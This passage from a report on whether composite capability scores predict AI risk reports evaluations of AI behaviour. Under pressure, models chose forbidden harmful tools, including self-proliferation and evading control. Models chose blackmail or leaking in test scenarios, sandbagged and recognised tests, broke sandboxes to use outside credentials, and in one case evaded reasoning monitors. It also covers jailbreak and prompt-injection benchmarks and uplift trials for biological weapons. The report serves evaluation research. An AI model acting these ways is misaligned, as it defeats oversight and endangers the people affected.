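The trial's models are now out of date. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks, and much stronger models have followed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written requests better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more cautious. After seeing the results, they predicted a success rate with models of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. But most of them had been wrong about the first trial, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

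No repeat of the trial with 2026 models was known as of late November 2026. Developers have instead made their tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that published papers tend to leave out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test in which a model tried to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own. These tests are closer to laboratory practice, but none measures what a person achieves with the model's help. They could become more relevant if models begin to run automated laboratories, because success would then depend less on a novice's manual skill.

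Trials are slow compared with the pace of releases. In its post, METR says that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas this trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. Cost was less of an obstacle, since the trial's $1.9 million fell between the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to use benchmarks for each release. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, might be able to support these trials.

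Developers could once argue that a model was safe because it knew less than experts. That argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most of these tests, but a high score does not show that a novice can use the knowledge. For now, this makes risk hard to judge for companies such as Anthropic, which sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

### Would a composite have done better?

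The link between test scores and harm was weakest where novices had to turn a model's answers into laboratory results. Models that did well on biology tests also gave wrong advice about the DNA task, so their advice was less reliable than their scores suggested. The trial did not test the final step, from laboratory skill to harm. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra notes that an attacker would also have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

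Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, if a new trial found success rates of 25% with AI models and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters judged that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because many other obstacles remain.

A composite score would have given no better reason than a biology score to expect that novices would fail, because it also measures how a model performs on tests and contains even less information about laboratory work.

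The trial cannot show which of the two scores predicts uplift better. Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so there is only one uplift estimate for all of them together, and it can't be related to differences in their scores. To compare the predictors, researchers would need separate results for models with similar composite scores but different biology scores. If uplift were higher for the models with better biology scores, the biology score would add predictive information beyond the composite. Each model would need its own group of participants, and with completion rates near 5%, each group would have to be much larger than the 77 people in this trial.

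## Safety benchmarks: does capability predict harmful behaviour?

The cyber and biology tests measure what a model can do, or help a person do, but not how often it would help an attacker or take a dangerous shortcut that nobody asked for. Developers use safety benchmarks to measure this behaviour, along with qualities such as honesty and fairness. If safety scores follow general capability, a composite score already contains most of their information. Otherwise, a risk assessment based on capability alone leaves out how the model tends to behave.

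### Which safety benchmarks followed capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether capability predicts safety benchmark results across 26 chat models. Their capability score was the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. It accounted for 71% of the variance in those results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher always meant safer.

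| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
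| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's opinion to please them | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely followed capability. They included GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than their supervisors, but Epoch AI treats the same questions as a test of capability. Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", which means presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

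The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, shows how this can happen. For a model that is equally confident in all its answers, the score is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time judges itself perfectly, and its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 85% confident and right 95% of the time misjudges itself by 10 points, but its score is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The second model does better only because it knows more answers. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

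### What high and low correlations mean

A high correlation with capability makes a safety score largely redundant. Capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the models' TruthfulQA ranks, and some of the remainder is noise, so TruthfulQA has little incremental validity over the composite. Truthfulness and capability may still be distinct, and two equally capable models could differ in truthfulness. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and such a wide range inflates correlations, as it did in the general-factor studies.

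A low correlation with capability does not show that a safety benchmark is valid. Random scores would also be unrelated to capability, and they would measure nothing. Establishing validity requires other evidence, such as agreement with another test of the same behaviour.

Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with positive correlations, because those let a developer raise a safety score by building a more capable model. A negative correlation is just as useful for prediction. The −0.67 correlation for sycophancy is about as strong as the average correlation between two of their capability benchmarks (0.68). Among these models, a composite capability score predicted fairly well which ones would tell users what they wanted to hear, and more capable models tended to do it more.

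The composite predicted dangerous knowledge even better, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 for biology, chemistry and cyber. This supports using a composite to estimate knowledge of dangerous subjects, at least for general-purpose models of that period. The composite was much worse at predicting whether a model would resist a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its safeguards.

### Three agent benchmarks, three rankings

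*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also compared safety benchmarks with one another. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by using software tools. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material its tools return. AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed a fourth benchmark, AgentDojo.

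How strongly R-Judge scores correlate with capability depends on the metric. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model correctly labels unsafe. Scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with specificity. For GPQA, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.07.

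The two scores differ because a model can catch unsafe records by labelling nearly every record unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B caught nearly all of the unsafe records but also labelled 96% of the harmless ones unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the harmless records safe but caught only a little over half of the unsafe ones. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

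Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and their rankings differed across the three benchmarks. The table shows four of these models, with a simple average as an overall safety score.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
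| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

GPT-4o has a higher average than Claude 3 Haiku, but on AgentHarm, GPT-4o met 53% of the criteria for completing the harmful tasks, compared with 19% for Claude 3 Haiku. A buyer who relied on the average would therefore choose the wrong model if their main worry was that customers would misuse it.

The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22. Like Zhu, Wang and colleagues also compared the components of their data with those of random data, and they found none large enough to count as a common factor. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a common factor, but the low correlations are a problem for any overall safety score. If every pair of three safety benchmarks correlated at 0.22, the average of two would account for about 8% of the variance in the third, compared with 58% for capability benchmarks that correlate at 0.7. Averaging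 capability benchmarks reduces noise because their results largely agree, whereas an average of safety benchmarks mostly reflects the weight its designer gave to each kind of behaviour.

Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. With the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, as if models better at recognising harmless actions were worse at refusing harmful ones. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower.

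### Willingness and ability in the same score

AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so its score mixes a model's propensity to attempt such tasks with its ability to complete them. Suppose one model attempts 10% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, while another attempts 80% and succeeds in 10%. Both complete 8% of the tasks, so the benchmark rates them equally safe. If their developers raise both success rates to 90%, the first model will complete 9% of the tasks and the second 72%. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, may have scored well partly because it lacked skill.

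Wang and colleagues separated the two more clearly by comparing capability, measured by MMLU and GPQA together, with results from three other tests. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with safe behaviour in fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone or leak information was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse. But there were large exceptions. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which had the highest GPQA score among the 18 models, did so in 1%. When the researchers added 19 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, although the change could be due to chance. Capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks among the original models (0.08) and a weak one in the larger set (0.34).

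The developer seemed to matter more. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability in the larger set and found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test. These shares are rough because they come from seven developers with only a few models each, but they suggest that training choices can make equally capable models behave quite differently.

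A safety sub-score did add information when it measured behaviour similar to the outcome. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, but only at 0.13 with safe behaviour in the blackmail scenarios. This fits Murphy's argument from employment testing that a specific measure predicts best when the outcome is equally specific. However, the 95% interval for the 0.72 correlation is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation between them doesn't show that AgentHarm predicts actual harm.

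### Choosing a forbidden tool

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to measure harmful behaviour independently of ability. They gave a model a task and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. They told the model not to use the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. Both tools were simulated and simple to use, so the choice between them did not depend on skill.

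The safe tool then failed every time the model called it. Up to 12 messages followed, each adding pressure, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening to replace the model. The simulation ended when the model used the harmful tool or the messages ran out. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it used the harmful tool.

On average, the 12 models tested chose the harmful tool in 19% of scenarios before any pressure and in 47% by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, at 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79%. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the harmful tool was not allowed. Models can know a rule without following it, which may be why ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, correlated so closely with capability in the earlier study.

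The scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with general capability, measured by ratings on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which replies people prefer. The paper is inconsistent about whether the more capable models were slightly more or slightly less likely to choose the harmful tool. With 12 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Highly capable models can still behave very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high LMArena ratings, but their final scores were 79% and 12%.

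The domain also made a large difference. Self-proliferation in this table means actions such as copying itself, acquiring resources or evading control.

| Harmful choices under pressure | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.7% | 11.7% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 4.3% | 10.3% | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 34.1% | 43.5% | 55.5% | 52.8% |

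The domains in PropensityBench ranked the models in much the same order, although o4-mini scored slightly safer than o3 in biology and chose the harmful tool about twice as often as o3 in cyber. Across the 12 models, the biology and cyber scores correlate at 0.92, far above the 0.22 that Wang and colleagues found between different safety benchmarks. An average over domains therefore summarises well how models compare on PropensityBench. Part of the agreement probably comes from the shared format, as with the capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied. The tools and messages differed between scenarios, but in every domain the model had to choose, under growing pressure, between a safe tool that kept failing and a harmful one that worked.

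Small changes to the test had large effects. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, o4-mini's score rose from 16% to 59%. Developers therefore cannot assume that a propensity score measured in one situation will hold in another.

### A high average with a weak part

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to people in distress. Simulated patients held conversations of up to 20 turns with the chatbots about problems that included suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. An AI judge, which agreed with a panel of clinicians on 94% of items, scored each chatbot on seven dimensions. The results cover 125 configurations of 33 models, with different system prompts and reasoning settings.

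The overall score combines all seven dimensions. The risk score combines two of them, recognising danger and exploring it, for example by asking how immediate it is and what might protect the person. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99, and risk scores from 52 to 96. One small model, Granite 4.0 H Micro, had the lowest score on both. Without it, the ranges narrow to 94 to 99 and 81 to 96, but risk scores still vary almost three times as much as overall scores.

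The overall score barely reflects this variation because nearly every configuration did well on the other dimensions. Supportive conversation, for example, averaged 99.8, while exploring risk averaged 80. If the seven dimensions count equally, a 14-point drop in exploring risk lowers the overall score by only 2 points. One configuration of Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 97.67 overall, but they scored 87 and 93 on exploring risk.

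The two scores nevertheless correlate at 0.88, partly because the overall score includes the risk score and partly because Granite scored far below the other models on both. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is 0.81. Even with a correlation this high, models with similar overall scores can still have very different risk scores, so someone choosing a chatbot for a crisis service would need the risk score.

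The same model can also behave differently when a company changes its instructions. Across 61 comparisons, a prompt that asked for warm, reflective conversation lowered the risk score more often than it raised it, but it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 87 to 93 at the same reasoning setting. More reasoning, which often helps on hard problems, lowered the risk score in 21 of 30 comparisons, by an average of 0.6 points over all 30. The risk score is only a benchmark result, because Vowels and colleagues did not measure whether any conversation affected what happened to a person.

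### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a serious objection to all this evidence. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models may conceal abilities, or that better scores may come from avoiding familiar test patterns, but they did not measure either. Their scenarios could look artificial to a model because the safe tool never works. Some pressure messages say that nobody is checking the model's actions, but the study doesn't show whether models believed them.

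If a model detects that it is being tested, the main risk is that its capability score will be too low. The model might deliberately fail a hacking test, but detecting the test can't help it solve a new problem that is beyond its ability. A high score on unfamiliar problems is therefore stronger evidence of a model's ability than a low one.

A propensity test can understate a model's tendency to misbehave if the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching. It can overstate that tendency if the model chooses the harmful tool because it can tell that nothing real will happen. Suppose model A recognises 80% of tests and always behaves safely in those, but misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real. Its misbehaviour rate on the test will be 4%. Model B never recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time. A looks safer on the test but would misbehave twice as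 often as B in real use.

Models' ability to recognise tests could also distort the measured relationship between capability and safety. If more capable models are better at spotting tests and behave well when they do, a study could find that they are safer, even if the opposite is true in real use.

K-Bench keeps its test material private, which stops developers from training on it, but a model could still detect that the patient is simulated. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients' language closely resembled that of real users. However, they could compare only conversations without any sign of risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded users in danger.

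Bad behaviour in a test can still be a useful warning. For example, OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or may have recognised that it was being tested.

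## Release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI rated the danger of new models mostly by testing them in particular domains and asking experts to judge the results. A composite score had a formal role only in deciding whether AI was speeding up AI research. Models' behaviour in safety tests also mattered, and reportedly stopped one release.

Both companies have a framework that lists the abilities they consider dangerous, and both publish system cards, which report their tests of each new model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains how such frameworks work. A company specifies in advance which abilities would create intolerable risk without safeguards, then tests its models for them. Some frameworks require certain safeguards for a model that reaches a threshold, while under others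 the company assesses the risk again with safeguards in place before deciding on release.

The table paraphrases four thresholds. Anthropic describes the two for weapons in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and the one for AI research in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI set out the cyber threshold before it released GPT-6 Astra.

| Company | Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
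|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 (chemical and biological) | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
| Anthropic | CB-2 (chemical and biological) | Replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace |
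| OpenAI | Critical in cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |

None of these definitions includes a test score, so the companies have to decide which results show that a model has reached a threshold.

### Anthropic's index of AI progress

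The threshold for AI research is meant to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Anthropic used to check for this with a set of research tasks, such as making code run faster on AI chips. A model that failed them probably lacked skills needed to speed up research. By the time of Mythos Preview, recent models did so well on the tasks that Anthropic could no longer use them as evidence that a model lacked those skills.

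Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), with Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks and models link the public results to the internal ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic looks at how fast the index is rising rather than its level. It takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model, leaves out models that did not beat their predecessors, and fits two straight lines to the scores over time, with a break at a chosen model. It then divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's. A ratio of 2 means capability is rising twice as fast after the break as before it.

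In an invented example, four models come out in months 0, 6, 12 and 15 and score 100, 107, 114 and 124. For simplicity, the pace in each period is calculated from only its first and last models. If the analyst puts the break at the third model, the early pace is 14 points a year and the late pace is 10 points in three months, or 40 a year, so the ratio is 2.9. If the break is at the second model, the early pace is still 14 points a year, but the late pace is 17 points in nine months, or about 23 a year, so the ratio is only 1.6. The choice of break can therefore put the ratio above or below 2.

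Anthropic tried three breakpoints for Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The model's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty.

Anthropic uses the ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI. It reasons that if capability is not rising faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up research much. This could be wrong if something else slowed progress at the same time. For example, if AI doubled the pace of research while a shortage of computing power halved it, the ratio would stay at 1.

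### Why the ratio could not settle the decision

Anthropic could not rule out acceleration from the ratio for Mythos Preview, so it had to work out the cause. It interviewed the researchers behind the model's main advances and concluded that AI had given them little help. It also noted that any help would have come from earlier models, so the ratio did not measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up later work.

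Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also depends on computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace through productivity alone would require a gain about ten times as large.

Anthropic based its final decision mainly on a qualitative judgement. It had used the model extensively and thought the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. A survey this small is weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report partly for its sample size and framing,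 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research.

The decision was closer for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the system card as estimating the slope ratio at 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Of 100 re-estimates, 32 gave a ratio of 2 or more. Anthropic still concluded that its use of the model was not doubling its rate of progress. Thezvi objects that these figures cannot justify that confidence.

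The ratio includes every cause of faster progress, however, while the threshold concerns only AI's contribution. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of the increase above the old pace and other causes account for the rest. AI's contribution would then raise the pace to

1 + (0.6 × 0.88) = 1.53

times its old level. At the top of the interval it would be 1.77, still below 2. If AI accounted for all of the increase, the upper figure would be 2.28. The decision therefore depends on an estimate of AI's share, which the composite does not provide.

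METR tried to estimate that share with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

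The measured ratio had left open whether Anthropic met the threshold. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, the company announced that it had met the threshold, in an update to its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to thezvi, the framework applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the specified acceleration, and the company based its determination on what it expected from future models.

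Some of the acceleration could also come from Anthropic catching up with competitors. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's public index and that the two companies' newest models are now about level. A company that adds money, staff and computing power can improve faster than before even if AI gives its researchers little extra help.

### Biology thresholds rest on biology tests

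Anthropic relies on domain tests for its chemical and biological thresholds. Its CB-1 tests on Mythos Preview included long virology tasks and attempts to get dangerous DNA orders past screening. One CB-2 test came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model received a small set of measurements, predicted how well new RNA sequences would work, and designed better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US labour market in machine learning for biology.

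Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's average score reached the top quarter of these people at both prediction and design but did not beat the best person at either. Anthropic describes this skill as necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences. A poor result on such a test is therefore reassuring, but judging the risk after a good result requires other evidence.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, although the evidence was mixed. In one exercise, people worked with the model for up to 16 hours on scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,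 and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were.

The quality of the plans seems more relevant to CB-2 than the time saved, because rare experts contribute judgement as well as speed. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. A domain score shows more clearly than a composite which skill is improving, but unless a company sets a pass mark in advance, it can interpret the same score as a pass or a fail.

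Anthropic's release plan also treats domains separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so any composite score measured without safeguards would be identical for both. Fable is available to everyone but has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable blocks tasks such as writing exploits and most biology research. Older models answer these requests instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cyber and Opus 5 handling biology.

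### OpenAI's separate risk categories

OpenAI rates each model separately for cyber, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. A High rating calls for safeguards, and Critical is the level above it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in cyber and in biology and chemistry, including the cheapest one, Luna. None reached High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI announced in August that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench without its usual safeguards, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures, and ExploitBench uses known flaws, while OpenAI's definition of Critical capability requires unknown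 ones.

Experts then tested Astra on well-defended software. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a browser, combined several attacks to break out of the browser's protected environment, and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. A benchmark could have indicated the risk, but the expert tests measured abilities much closer to those in the threshold's definition.

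OpenAI still released the model, but the Critical rating led it to restrict who could use some of the model's cyber skills. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. The public version can review code for security problems, but OpenAI said it would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

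OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper version, GPT-6.2 Sol. The table shows their ratings, which thezvi quotes from the system card, beside those of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

The composite score alone would have given little reason to rate the two newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, differently. According to thezvi, they are very close on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, although several other tests show large differences. But only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested this category with tasks such as finding out why a research experiment had failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and reducing the time needed to train a small language model.

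Domain tests can also give conflicting results. In OpenAI's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored little or no better than GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and performed below its ability on them. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results. In either case, a single biology sub-score would be an uncertain basis for lowering a model's rating.

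The two companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cyber. Mythos 5.2 scores about the same on Epoch AI's general index, but Anthropic decided that it had not reached the second tier of Anthropic's own cyber scale. That tier requires a model to run cyber operations completely on its own, develop new attack methods and adapt when defenders respond. The ratings may differ mainly because the companies define their thresholds differently.

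### When behaviour decides

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its capabilities but shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. Neither a domain test of hacking skill nor an overall capability score would have measured whether the model stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol.

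When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that a model can become very good at reaching a goal and still act against a person's intentions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. He added that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down or hold back further scaling if it was not confident enough in safety.

More capable models do not always behave worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, despite being much better at hacking. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos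 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security.

The improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use, outside testers and attempts to examine the models' inner workings. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI still released it, but with stronger monitoring.

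### No more capable than a safe model

Most new models are not the most capable ever made, and testing every one as thoroughly as GPT-6 Astra would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cheaper approach, the relative assessment, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, the developer infers that the new model is safe too. If the two are about equally capable and the older one was safe because of its safeguards, the new model needs similar safeguards.

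Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Composite scores suit this comparison because a general measure covers more skills than any one domain test. The Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with many specialised skills, and notes that general tests can reveal jumps that specialised ones miss.

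A relative assessment fails when a model improves in a narrow area that matters for a particular harm but its overall score barely changes, which the Forum acknowledges can happen. Comparing the models on domain benchmarks as well as general ones reduces this problem if the benchmarks cover the improved skill. The Forum also warns about new kinds of ability. For example, a model that can interpret photographs might be more useful in a biology laboratory than a text-only model with higher general scores.

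The approach also fails if a model scores low because it refuses questions or deliberately underperforms. Small increases between releases can add up too. If a developer approves each new model because it scores at most 3 ECI points above the last, five releases can add 15 points, about a year's progress at the recent pace. Comparing every release with the same older model avoids this. thezvi has a related worry about Anthropic, which argues that a new model's behaviour is safe by listing changes from its previous argument. He worries that each change may look too small to matter, even if together they undermine the original reasoning.

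### Missing a skill that the harm requires

In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill without which a particular harm is very difficult to cause, and the developer then tests whether the model lacks it. The Forum's example is practical laboratory skill, since a lack of it may prevent novices from making biological weapons. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is some evidence that this obstacle remained in mid-2025, at least for people with little training.

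This inference can support release even when a model scores highly in the rest of the domain. If an attack requires both designing a virus and growing it, a model that excels at design but can't help with growing viruses may not help a novice succeed. A biology sub-score that averaged the two skills could hide this weakness, so developers have to test each skill separately.

The inference fails if attackers can get the missing skill elsewhere or do without it. A trained virologist may already know how to grow viruses and need help only with design. Criminals might hire someone, buy a ready-made tool or choose an easier method of attack. A skill can be a bottleneck for one group of attackers but not for another, and developers need to reassess which skills are bottlenecks as tools and prices change.

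A poor test can also make a skill look absent. One outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem that took five insights to solve. The model found four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but its testing time was severely limited. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what the model could do. The model might have found the fifth insight with more time, which would matter if that insight were a bottleneck.

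If a model passes every bottleneck test, a developer can simulate a large part of the harmful project from beginning to end. The Forum calls this a threat simulation, and the laboratory trial was close to one. The developer does not have to guess which skill matters most, but the simulation is slower and more expensive. The Forum therefore suggests that developers can start with a relative assessment and use the more demanding ones only if necessary.

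### The cost of missing a dangerous model

A hypothetical example shows when saving money this way is worthwhile. A company has 20 models, 4 of which exceed a dangerous level of hacking skill. A composite score costs 1 unit per model, flags 3 of the 4 dangerous models and raises 5 false alarms. A domain test costs 10 units per model, flags all 4 and raises 2 false alarms.

The company could also use a two-stage rule, giving the domain test only to the 8 models the composite flagged. The composite costs 20 units for all the models, and the domain tests cost another 80. If the domain test clears 4 of the 5 false alarms, the company finds 3 dangerous models and has 1 false alarm.

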